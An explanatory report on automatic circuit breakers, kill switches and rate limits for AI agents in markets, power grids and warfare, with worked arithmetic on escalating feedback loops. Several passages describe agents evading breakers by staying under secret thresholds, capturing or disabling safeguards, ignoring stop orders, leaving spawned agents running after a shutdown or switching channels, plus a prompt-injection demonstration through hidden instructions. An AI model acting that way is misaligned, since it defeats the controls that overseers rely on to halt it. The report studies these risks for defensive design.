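# Automatic circuit breakers for AI systems in finance, energy and defence

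## How machines escalate and what a circuit breaker does

A circuit breaker automatically halts or limits an activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold, and allows the activity to resume later. The name comes from the electrical device that cuts a current when it grows too strong. Stock exchanges use breakers to pause trading after sharp price moves, and power grids use them to disconnect faulty equipment. Financial regulators and AI researchers have begun to ask whether AI systems need something similar. They worry mostly about speed. Automated systems that react to one another can fall into an escalating loop, in which each response is larger or faster than the last, and the loop can finish before anyone has understood it.

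### Two sellers and a book about flies

One of the clearest and slowest recorded examples of escalation involved two booksellers on Amazon. In the spring of 2011, Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work from 1992 that had gone out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones at well over a million dollars each. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), Eisen's post listed in the AI Incident Database, describes the pattern he found by reloading the page day after day. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

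Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy profnath's to fill an order, so it asked enough to cover that purchase and leave a margin. Together, the two rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every full round. The prices therefore rose by some 27 percent a round and doubled about every three rounds. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) records the higher of the two opening prices as $2,198,177.95. Ten more rounds would raise that to about $23.7 million, which matches the actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

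The next day someone finally noticed, and profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's program then cut its own price to $134.97. Eisen didn't see the loop begin, but if the two sellers started from roughly those prices, it had run for about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, including about forty rounds before his laboratory tried to buy the book. Neither program had what he calls a "built-in sanity check".

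The episode was harmless, and it involved only two participants, fixed multipliers and a single number to watch. Loops in financial markets are messier and much faster (the usual example is the 2010 flash crash in American shares), but the same arithmetic is the starting point for understanding them.

### Loop gain and growth time

Loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied each time it goes round the loop. The disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. When several machines are in the loop, the loop gain is the product of their individual gains, so it can't be worked out from one machine's rule alone. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, prices would rise if bordeebook's multiplier was above about 1.0017 and drift down if it was lower. The small-gain condition in control engineering is a formal version of the requirement that the product stay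 below 1.

After *n* rounds at a constant gain *g*, a disturbance has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *n*. Solving for the number of rounds it needs to grow by a factor *k*, and multiplying by the cycle time (how long one round takes), gives

time to grow by a factor *k* = cycle time × ln *k* / ln *g*

With a gain of 1.01, each response is one percent larger than the last, and a tenfold rise takes ln 10 / ln 1.01, or about 231 rounds. That is under a quarter of a second at one round per millisecond, but nearly eight months at one round per day, the pace of the two booksellers.

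| Loop gain | Rounds for a tenfold rise | At one round per millisecond | At one round per minute | At one round per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 231 | 0.23 seconds | 3.9 hours | 231 days |
| 1.268 (the booksellers) | 9.7 | 0.01 seconds | 9.7 minutes | 9.7 days |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0.003 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 3.3 days |

The time available to react is proportional to the cycle time, so a loop that runs ten times more slowly leaves ten times as long. A small reduction in gain adds much more time when the gain is already close to 1. Going from 1.02 to 1.01 roughly doubles the time, while going from 2 to 1.9 hardly changes it. At a gain of 1 or below, the growth stops altogether.

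The formula assumes that the gain stays constant. The booksellers' gain did, to several decimal places, but that is unusual. Traders run out of money, batteries run flat, and new participants push the gain up, so a growth time calculated this way is an estimate that applies only while the gain is steady. A loop with a gain of 1.01 is also hard to detect from a single round, because the change is only one percent, which looks insignificant in most markets and networks.

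### The parts of a breaker

Suppose that Amazon, which could see both listings, had run a breaker on them. It would have needed six parts.

A circuit breaker starts with a measurement, here the listed price. The trip condition is the rule that sets which readings, over which period, trigger the breaker. Amazon might have frozen any textbook whose price passed $1,000, or any whose price more than doubled within a week. From a starting price of $134.97, the doubling rule would have tripped in the third round, at about $275, and the $1,000 rule in the ninth, at roughly $1,150. Either rule would have stopped the escalation weeks before Eisen saw it.

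Both rules can produce false trips, which are halts triggered by harmless activity. A seller who corrects a misplaced decimal point triggers the doubling rule, and a dealer with a truly rare book triggers the other. A breaker can also fail to stop a dangerous loop, which is called a missed trip. For example, a loop that gains five percent a day rises by only about 41 percent in a week, too little to trigger the doubling rule. Tightening a threshold to avoid missed trips generally produces more false ones.

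Exchanges deal with part of this by measuring price moves against two reference prices. Draft rules from 2025 by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) would require trading venues to base their breakers on both a static and a dynamic reference price, unless a venue can show its national regulator that one is enough. The static reference, typically the price at the last auction, makes it possible to detect a steady drift in small steps. The dynamic reference, typically the price of the last trade, is used to detect sudden jumps. Venues would also have to document how they choose thresholds and review that method at least once a year. The method would have to take account of each instrument's liquidity and volatility, and of how often the breaker has tripped in previous years.

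The third part is the action the breaker takes. ESMA recognises two main forms. A trading halt stops all order matching, while a price collar lets trading continue only within a price band. Amazon could likewise have hidden the listing or refused any further increase.

What the action leaves behind has to be a safe state, a condition in which the halted system can stay without causing further harm. For a book listing almost anything will do. For a chemical plant very little will, as Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, explains at some length. A running process holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and an operator who cuts the power without regard to them may cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Plants therefore rely on what engineers call a safety instrumented system: sensors, logic and shutdown valves that take the process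 to a predefined safe state, in a set order, once a measured condition crosses a threshold. In a common arrangement the loss of power or signal also drives the plant there, so that a broken breaker fails towards the stop. (This protects against accidents better than against enemies. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that its makers had built to reprogram the safety controllers themselves, and they found it only because it had shut the plant down by mistake.)

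Halting one train on a railway changes what is safe for the trains behind it. Halting an AI agent, a system built on a language model that plans, acts through software tools and reacts to the results, is also difficult. The agent may have scheduled tasks and sent instructions before the halt, and Perez points out that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but it does not define that state.

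The next step is the handover, in which control passes from the automated system to a person. How hard this is depends almost entirely on the safe state. A frozen book listing can be left over a weekend. If the halted system cannot be left alone for long, the person taking over has to understand the situation and act at once, so the handover becomes part of the safety mechanism. In its draft, ESMA also makes a modest provision for human control of the breaker, asking venues to plan in advance for situations in which staff must manually override its parameters.

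The last element is the reset, which sets out how the system restarts and who can authorise it. Restarting both sellers' programs unchanged would have restarted the loop from a slightly lower point. Under the ESMA draft, venues that use halts would publish the minimum length of a halt, so traders would know the earliest that trading could resume. AI law is less developed on this point. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found seven with binding requirements to stop a system and none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

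### The time budget

A breaker with all six parts can still be useless if it is late. Detection, action and any handover that safety requires must together finish before serious harm occurs:

detection time + action time + handover time (where safety depends on it) < time to serious harm

Car engineers use an inequality closely related to this one. The safety standard ISO 26262 defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time between a fault in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems and a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. The start of the interval is easy to record, but current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), a paper from the automotive industry. If that is so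 for cars, whose physics engineers know well, estimates of when a market or a conflict reaches the point of serious harm deserve much less confidence.

For an escalating loop, the growth formula gives the right-hand side of the inequality and shows how the threshold affects the time left to act. Suppose the gain is 1.01, a round takes a millisecond, and the breaker trips when the disturbance reaches half the harmful level. The disturbance then doubles in 70 more rounds, which leaves 0.07 seconds for everything after the trip. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the harmful level extends this to 0.23 seconds but causes more false trips. Both times are too short for anyone to read a warning, let alone take over. With the same gain and one round a day, tripping at half the harmful level leaves ten weeks, which is enough time for a person to respond.

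ESMA's draft rules for European trading venues call for real-time alerts from the monitoring of trading systems to go out within five seconds of the event. That is prompt for staff watching a screen, but a loop that repeats every millisecond can run 5,000 times in five seconds. Such alerts can help people decide what to do after a halt. Catching the loop requires controls that act on the orders themselves, such as price collars, which automatically block orders outside the permitted range.

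### Kill switches and rate limits

Circuit breakers and kill switches fail in different ways, so it helps to distinguish them, although people often mention them together. Breeden (2026), for example, asked in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, whether markets full of AI agents need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches".

A kill switch shuts a system down or cancels its outstanding actions, usually on a person's order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) legally defines it for trading firms as the ability to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The definition does not cover completed trades. A breaker trips automatically, whereas people can't be relied on to use a kill switch even when the danger is obvious. Perez describes a man who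 was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died.

A rate limit caps how many actions a participant may take in a given period, and it applies at all times. It can lengthen a loop's cycle time without changing the gain. If a limit slows a loop from one round per millisecond to one per second, the tenfold rise at a gain of 1.01 takes just under four minutes instead of a quarter of a second. That may give a person time to step in, but the loop still grows, and participants may undo some of the benefit by sending fewer, larger orders.

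European law already treats order limits, circuit breakers and kill functions as separate tools. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second and to have mechanisms for managing volatility, a category that includes circuit breakers. Venues must also be able to use a kill function to cancel a member's orders, for instance when the member requests it or has been suspended.

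The term "circuit breaker" also refers to a software design pattern that stops a program from calling a failing service, and to a method of training AI models to refuse harmful requests. Both are separate from the subject of this report.

### Three views

People disagree about how far to rely on circuit breakers, and there are roughly three positions. One is that a shared operator, such as an exchange, grid operator or platform, should have an automatic stop that can halt every participant at once. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose something of this kind in *Distributional AGI Safety* for markets in which AI agents trade with one another, with responses ranging from rate limits to a full pause, and conditions for resuming. They treat it as one safeguard among many because they expect no single measure to suffice.

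Another position is to design the machines and the pace of their interactions so that gain stays low, cycles stay long and a central stop is seldom needed. The last is to keep people in the gravest decisions from the start rather than trust automatic stops. This approach must account for the speeds in the table above, and Breeden thinks that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic".

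Much of the disagreement is about facts. Trading halts may calm a market or rush people into selling before trading stops. Disconnecting part of a power grid may protect the rest or overload it. It is unclear how well any trip condition can distinguish a dangerous loop from ordinary fast activity, and whether AI agents make such loops more common than simpler programs did. Opposing militaries have no shared operator and may not accept one. An AI system might not stop when told to, or several parties might each claim the right to give the order. If a person is meant to take over, someone has to find out whether people can do so in the time available.

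## The case for an automatic stop run by the exchange, grid operator or platform

Amazon could see both booksellers' prices and could have frozen both listings. The argument for a shared operator starts with this ability to see and stop both sides. Participants in an escalating loop usually can't see all of it and have little reason to stop first, and their staff react too slowly to halt it.

### Why participants don't stop a loop themselves

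The two booksellers could look up each other's prices, but firms whose AI agents deal with one another often know less. A firm can log everything its own agents do and still miss the wider pattern they belong to, because its records don't cover other firms' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, calls this a population-scale monitoring gap. An exchange, by contrast, has a record of every order placed on it.

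A participant who spots the loop can end it by stopping if only two parties are involved. In larger markets, many traders react in parallel to the same price, so the loop gain is roughly the sum of their contributions. With 100 equal traders and a gain of 1.05, one trader stopping lowers the gain only to 1.0395, and a tenfold rise takes 59 rounds instead of 47. That trader has given up its business to give everyone else twelve more rounds. Five traders would have to stop to bring the gain below 1, and each would rather leave it to the others.

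The operator has the easier option of cutting everyone's activity by five percent, which lowers the gain just as much without putting any trader at a disadvantage to rivals. This is probably the best argument for a shared operator, and the cut doesn't require a full halt.

Some evidence suggests that restraint fails without an enforcer. Reid and colleagues point to GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. These games tested overuse, so they are better evidence about the incentive to hold back than about escalation. In other cases, the participants profit from the loop while outsiders are harmed. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three stations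 rose by about 36 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms could not communicate directly. Sellers in that position have no reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues add that safety checks take computing power and time, so cautious agents may lose business to careless ones.

In the fastest loops, people can decide only what happens after a halt, so *Distributional AGI Safety* allows for giving some automated overseers the authority to interrupt agents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues for preparing the stop in advance, as nuclear engineers do with rapid-shutdown systems for reactors. Such breakers are automatic and quick to reset, while emergency measures that authorities escalate step by step are much harder to undo. The paper also judges that installing breakers now would be relatively easy politically.

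### A breaker for a market of agents

The most developed design comes from Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published it in December 2025. They worry mainly that general intelligence might first emerge from a network of specialised agents rather than a single system. They propose that such agents trade inside a sandbox, a market connected to the outside world only through monitored gates. The breaker is one of the market's rules and works in four steps.

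The breaker first monitors the whole market for signs of trouble. Apart from general measures of volatility and systemic risk, Tomašev and colleagues list three signals: a rapid rise in the frequency of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which new tools (software that agents can call on to do something) appear. The first is a plausible symptom of an escalating loop. The other two relate more to the fear that a network will gain power or abilities faster than anyone can test them, so the breaker has two rather different jobs.

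When a signal crosses its threshold, the market can start by raising transaction costs or limiting request rates for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. The strongest response is to pause all non-essential agent activity.

A halt then automatically sends the anomaly for analysis. Full operation resumes only after a person or system has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. If the analysis finds that the halt was unwarranted, a separate procedure should let the interrupted work resume safely. That requires the market to track every subtask an agent has passed to others, because stopping the first agent doesn't stop the agents working on those subtasks.

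Tomašev and colleagues also want the trip conditions kept secret from participants. An agent that knows the limit can keep its bursts of transactions just below it and so avoid tripping the breaker. But honest participants can't plan for a limit they don't know, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that the operator applies the rule evenly.

The design doesn't set numerical thresholds or define "non-essential". It also doesn't specify who classifies the anomaly, how long that may take, or what happens if the analysts can't agree. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central machinery and then disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. They call for accountable governors but don't design the institution.

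### A worked example

A scenario that Reid and colleagues describe could occur in an online marketplace where shops' agents book parcel deliveries from couriers' agents. One courier cuts its price slightly, and many shops' agents switch to it at once. The courier responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all switch to the next cheapest courier, which then raises its price too.

Suppose each wave takes ten seconds and brings 1.2 times as many booking requests as the last, and the payment system fails when requests reach sixteen times their usual number. The hypothetical circuit breaker below applies the graded approach to this market.

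| Trip condition | Automatic action |
|---|---|
| Level 1: requests reach twice the usual number for that time of the week | The fee per request rises tenfold for the busiest agents |
| Level 2: requests reach four times the usual number | Each owner may send only one request a minute |
| Level 3: requests reach eight times the usual number | New bookings and cancellations stop, while booked deliveries and urgent medical orders go ahead |
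| One owner's agents hold 30 percent of unsold delivery slots | That owner can't buy more until its share falls below 20 percent |
| Agents publish new tools at five times the usual rate | The marketplace withholds the new tools until staff have checked them |

Without a breaker, requests exceed sixteen times the usual number after 160 seconds. Level 3 alone triggers the pause at 120 seconds, 40 seconds earlier.

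The lower levels delay the pause considerably. Level 1 trips after 40 seconds. If the higher fee reduces growth to 1.1 times per wave, requests take another 70 seconds to reach level 2. The limit of one request a minute then stretches each wave from ten seconds to a minute, so level 3 takes another eight minutes to trip. By then nearly ten minutes have passed, and staff have had time to look at the problem before the pause. If the fee had brought growth below 1, the surge would have died out without a pause.

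In this example, the marketplace has to count the requests it refuses as well as those it accepts, or its own limit would hide the growing number of requests. It has to freeze cancellations because the agents are cancelling one courier to book another. It also has to apply limits to owners rather than agents, since an owner could otherwise get round them by running more agents.

Grading also reduces the harm from false trips. On a busy day before Christmas, an unnecessary level 3 trip prevents nearly every shop from booking. An unnecessary level 1 trip makes requests ten times more expensive for the busiest shops but lets everyone keep booking, so the operator can set the level 1 threshold fairly low.

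After a pause, staff would have to decide whether the cause was an ordinary rush, a fault or an attack. If it was a rush, they could reopen the marketplace at once. If the couriers' pricing was at fault, they would first require a change to the pricing rule. They could then reopen with a limit of one request per owner per minute, and lift the limit once requests had stayed below twice the usual number for ten minutes. If staff still didn't know the cause after half an hour, somebody would have to choose between reopening anyway and leaving the shops without deliveries.

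### Who could run it

The marketplace has an owner and a contract that binds every member, but many places where agents may interact have neither. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Example | Who can see the whole loop | Who can halt everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One company's internal agents | The company | The company |
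| Federated governance | Sellers' pricing agents on one marketplace | The platform, if members share their data | The platform, under rules that members have accepted |
| Open environments | Agents dealing with strangers on the open web | Nobody | Nobody, though owners can limit their own agents |

When one company controls all the agents in a system, the main difficulty is stopping every one of them. An agent may have started others, which can keep running unnoticed after it stops. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the shutdown signal down the whole chain and limiting how long each agent can run, in case the signal gets lost. A company can also wrongly assume that it controls every agent involved. A customer-service agent built to talk to people becomes part of a wider system as soon as a customer sends an agent of their own.

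A shared breaker fits most naturally under federated governance. The platform would monitor all the agents for signs that no member could detect alone, such as mass switching between sellers or prices that move in step, and respond with rate limits or a pause. Reid and colleagues also list mandatory transaction delays, which slow a loop before any breaker trips. The shared breaker works only if the members' agreement requires them to share monitoring data, including data that might show they were profiting from a forbidden pattern.

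Even then, the platform can halt only what passes through it. An agent may follow a link from another party and continue the dealings elsewhere, including a loop that the platform's breaker had stopped. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram, a chat service. Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt an agentic system, from the model down to the power supply, and finds that no single one stops the whole system. If an agent loses access to one tool, its program may retry, pick another tool or find a different channel.

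The case for a stop run by a shared operator does not extend to open environments, which have no such operator. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a public server that supplies tools to many firms' agents. Someone hides instructions in one tool's responses, some agents pass them on, and within hours they are running in dozens of organisations that have no business relationship. No single operator could halt this cascade. A halt would have to cover several platforms at once, and different registries of tools and models would have to roll back their contents together.

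The components of such a system already exist separately. Stock markets have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and cybersecurity teams coordinate their responses to incidents. But no standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt caused disruption, which gives it a reason to hesitate even when it has the technical means to act.

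Until someone resolves this, Reid and colleagues can only suggest that firms limit their own agents, for example by capping their rate of actions, total resource use and tool calls. They concede that choosing the thresholds is "non-trivial" and don't propose any. Such caps also wouldn't stop an outsider with many identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly ninety each.

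Reid and colleagues argue that circuit breakers spanning several platforms will be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents are established. Their report identifies the gaps but doesn't recommend a policy, and it doesn't commit the Australian government to any action.

### What the Bank of England has proposed

Finance already has shared operators and trading halts, which might make a breaker for AI easier to adopt there. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the idea at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, but only as a question for research.

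She described joint experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank (Project Logos), which use simulated markets to study which features of AI agents might cause herding. She said that work "can also explore" whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether agents could take public policy objectives into account, and whether markets need guardrails that "would limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She proposed no rule, threshold or date. She noted that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

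Some coverage of Breeden's speech was firmer than the speech itself. AGCC, a chamber of commerce in Aberdeen, wrote that she had "called for" a kill switch. A news report by Seers (2026) was closer, describing the breakers as measures under consideration. The Bank may have hardened its view since then. On 30 September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) attributed a more definite demand to the governor, Andrew Bailey. But a kill switch may apply to one firm's system, whereas Breeden was asking about a stop for an entire market.

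A conventional circuit breaker can trip on a price move without anyone knowing the cause. If a breaker is meant for faulty AI models, the operator must either establish within moments that such models are responsible or halt trading generally, as a conventional breaker does. Breeden didn't say which she had in mind, whether human traders would also have to stop, or who would coordinate the halt across competing exchanges.

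### A breaker for the battlefield

The most ambitious version applies the idea to war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an essay by the army officer Kyle Brown, the mathematician Julian Gould and the ethicist Jesse Hamilton, warns that opposing military AI systems could escalate a skirmish before commanders understood it. Requiring human approval might not prevent this, because a commander with minutes to judge a warning of invasion may accept the machine's recommendation. Brown, Gould and Hamilton think that oversight on one side could only delay escalation unless something halts all sides.

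One proposal is to use an "escalation metric" to measure how fast a conflict is growing. The metric might combine the increase in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. International treaties would require every military AI system to contain a breaker tied to this metric. If the conflict escalated too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and by the AI systems that advise commanders. Surveillance and reconnaissance would stay on, so commanders could use the pause to find out what was happening.

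This safe state is attractive in theory because it limits what the machines may do but still lets the people in charge see what is happening. But the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay concedes the central problem, which is that a battlefield has no authority equivalent to an exchange that can trip its own breaker. Without a shared operator, the treaty would have to rely on matching devices inside rival armies. The essay cites the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for this kind of cooperation.

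They also acknowledge that an aggressor might reach its objectives while staying below the threshold. To address this, they propose a metric that captures subtler aggression and rules that let defenders respond in proportion, although each exception gives the attacker's systems something to react to. They accept that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats in exchange for avoiding a wider war, and suggest that the Pentagon test breakers in simulations first.

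The essay doesn't specify how to weight the parts of the metric, who would take the measurements, where to set the threshold, how long a pause should last or who could end it. Two armies working from their own intelligence would probably arrive at different figures, so their breakers would trip at different times and one side would hold its fire while the other was still attacking.

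## The case for limits inside each machine and slower interaction

A breaker acts only after something has gone wrong, and two rival armies with separate breakers may not agree on when that has happened. These problems hardly matter if the loop gain stays below 1, because the disturbance then shrinks with each round of reactions and dies out without a halt, a handover or a reset. Advocates of limits inside each machine want them to keep the gain low, along with enforced delays to allow more time to respond if it rises anyway.

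### The small-gain condition

Under a theorem from control engineering, as stated in *Diversity and Interaction Quality of a Heterogeneous Multi-Agent System* (2025), two systems that feed into each other form a stable loop if each is stable alone and the product of their gains is below 1. "Gain" has a stricter meaning here than it had for the booksellers. It is the largest ratio of output to input that a system can produce for any input, including untested ones.

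Suppose one machine never returns more than *a* times the disturbance it receives, and the other never returns more than *b* times. One trip round the loop then leaves at most *ab* times the original disturbance, and *n* trips leave at most (*ab*)ⁿ times. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.8, the product is 0.9, and less than a tenth of the disturbance remains after 22 trips. The disturbance shrinks even though the second machine can amplify it, because the first at least halves it.

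Of the two booksellers, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, so the condition caps bordeebook's multiplier at about 1.0017. The cap would also have ruined bordeebook's business, since it could have added only 17 cents to the price of a $100 book.

Suppose bordeebook had added a flat $30 to profnath's price instead. An extra dollar on profnath's price would then add exactly one dollar to bordeebook's, giving a loop gain of 0.9983. That meets the condition, but prices would still climb for a long time, because the $30 pushes them up again in every round. They would level off at

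final price = push per round / (1 − loop gain) = $30 / 0.0017, or about $17,650

At one round a day, the price would take more than a year to get halfway there. Holding it to $200 with the same $30 margin would require a gain of 0.85, so profnath would have to undercut by 15 percent. A gain just below 1 prevents endless growth but still allows a very large rise, so a careful designer would aim well below 1.

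A price ceiling is cruder and easier to apply. Bordeebook's programmer could have set one without knowing anything about profnath's rule. With a ceiling of $200, bordeebook's original rule would have hit the limit two rounds after $134.97, and profnath's price would have settled at $199.66. At the ceiling, bordeebook stops responding to further increases in profnath's price, so the gain for those increases is zero.

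The small-gain condition is also stricter than necessary. Many loops violate it but remain stable because the response opposes the disturbance, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a warm room. A regulator who demanded low gain from every machine would therefore restrict some useful ones, including trading programs that buy heavily when prices fall. To avoid rejecting stable loops, *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) adds a second test, on the timing of the response, and requires a loop to pass at least one of the two at each frequency. It also shows how to check a large system from limits on the gains of its smallest parts, working upwards one connection at a time.

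### Why the gain is hard to guarantee

Even in engineered systems, the guarantee may cover only some situations. *A Small-Gain-Like Framework for Large-Signal Stability Evaluation of Multi-Converter Systems* (2026) applies a similar condition to converters, the electronics that connect solar farms and batteries to a power grid. The condition holds while the angles between the converters, which measure how far they are out of step, stay within certain limits. The paper identifies a set of starting points from which the system never leaves those limits. If a disturbance pushes the grid outside that set, the guarantee no longer applies.

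Another problem in markets is that the number of participants changes. The contributions of traders reacting in parallel add up, so 100 equal traders must each contribute less than 0.01 to keep the total below 1. If another 100 join, the limit for each falls to 0.005, even though nobody's program has changed. A firm can't work out its own share without knowing who else is trading, so somebody has to divide the total among firms.

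Systems that reason in language are harder still, because it is difficult to put an upper limit on how strongly they react. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording. A slightly different headline might turn "hold" into "sell everything", a very large change in output for a tiny change in input. Applying the theorem requires knowing the largest possible reaction, and tests can show only the largest one observed so far.

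The gain also depends on how the owner sets the model up. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) describes experiments in which language models forecast prices in simulated markets. In markets where a forecast of higher prices pushed the price up, as it might for shares, the models followed trends much as human subjects did, which can amplify price movements. They showed no clear trend-following in markets where such a forecast pushed the price down. Their behaviour also depended strongly on how much of the past they could remember, and less on the setting that controls randomness. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and current models may behave differently. But owners can't assume that a gain measured with one memory setting in one market will hold with a different setting or in a different market.

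Training adds to the uncertainty, because a system that keeps learning may have a different gain next month. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) write of AI agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". These uncertainties make it unrealistic, at least for now, to prove that a language model will always react mildly. Limiting what the model can do in response is much easier.

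### Bounds that people adjust at their own pace

Manheim (2018) argues in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* that machines are too fast for a person to approve each action, and that slowing them to human speed removes much of the reason for using them. He proposes that people instead set bounds on what a machine may do and let it run at full speed within them.

The strictest version uses bounds that engineers can prove safe. Manheim's example is a set of rules for self-driving cars. A car may follow any driving policy it has learned, as long as it stays far enough behind the car in front to stop safely even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres a second. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in about 56 metres. The car behind takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared,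 so it travels 90 metres. A gap of 34 metres is just enough, whichever policy the car has learned.

Such proofs require a full understanding of how the system behaves, which nobody has for a financial market. Manheim treats market circuit breakers as a much weaker alternative. They limit how far a price may move, but the limit is a rule of thumb that isn't based on a model of the market. He cites momentum ignition as evidence that this leaves gaps. In momentum ignition, a trader's algorithm sets off a price move to draw other algorithms into following it.

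His own proposal, the dynamic safety envelope, lies between the two. Automated monitoring tracks the system and helps people choose the bounds. People can adjust the bounds over hours or weeks as conditions change, while the machine keeps making its own decisions every millisecond. An electricity supplier could run ten thousand home batteries this way. The software could trade every second as long as the fleet's total output changed by no more than five megawatts a minute, and engineers could lower that limit before a stormy week.

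Manheim's main example is software that bans propaganda accounts. An attacker could feed it misleading messages until it learned to ban the attacker's opponents. In his design, a statistical test checks for sudden changes in the accounts' behaviour. If the test finds one, the software can stop and wait for review, or leave the suspect data out of its training until someone has checked it. A separate rule might require human approval before the software suspends certain kinds of account.

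Manheim suggests that a regulator or an industry consortium could set the bounds instead of the machine's owner, which would also help divide the gain in a crowded market. He knew of no such system in 2018 and called the idea essentially a stop-gap. It is weakest when conditions change suddenly, because the machine keeps working within bounds meant for the old conditions until people revise them. The bounds must therefore be cautious enough to cover that delay.

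### Limits that trading firms already have

Trading firms have worked under fixed limits for years. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange and covers their own orders and their customers'. According to SEC guidance, brokers must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold, and must reject individual orders whose price or size appears to be a mistake.

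The rule also allows only authorised people to use the trading systems and requires that surveillance staff receive reports immediately after each trade (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

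The European Commission's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading firms, known as RTS 6, is more detailed. Before a firm releases a trading algorithm, it must limit the positions the algorithm can build up, the orders it can send, and the number of venues and financial instruments it can use. Each order must then pass checks on its price, value and volume, and a separate limit applies to the number of messages the firm sends.

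RTS 6 also requires an automatic limit on repetition. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on. This can catch a slow loop that a limit on order size would miss. Suppose a program's orders start at 100 shares and grow by one percent a round. They would take 463 rounds to reach a limit of 10,000 shares, but a limit of 200 repetitions would stop the program when its orders reach about 730 shares.

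The kill function must be able to cancel orders selectively, so a firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA (2017) has explained that the kill function doesn't require firms to link all their systems to a single button. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. Their annual stress tests have to include twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

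Recent changes to these rules have been modest. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, which restricts trading at prices worse than the best displayed on other venues. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists the market access rule among several that would need conforming amendments because they refer to the provisions being abolished. In Europe, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing in February to help national regulators supervise algorithmic trading, including trading that uses AI. It leaves RTS 6 unchanged. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that ESMA treats automatic blocks on orders as mandatory and strongly recommends additional warnings to traders. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, as Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* points out, but its limits apply whatever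 program sends the order.

These rules show that firms can check orders automatically at trading speed, but they don't guarantee that the checks work. In 2012, for example, faulty software at Knight Capital flooded the market with orders. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, describes firms that exempted some aggressively priced orders from their price checks or set unreasonable capital thresholds for their trading desks.

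The design also has a gap, because the rules mostly limit how much one firm can trade or lose, and none of them limits the loop gain. A hundred firms could each stay within their thresholds while together selling far more than the market could absorb. The limits reduce the damage any one firm can do, but they can't ensure that a disturbance in the market dies out.

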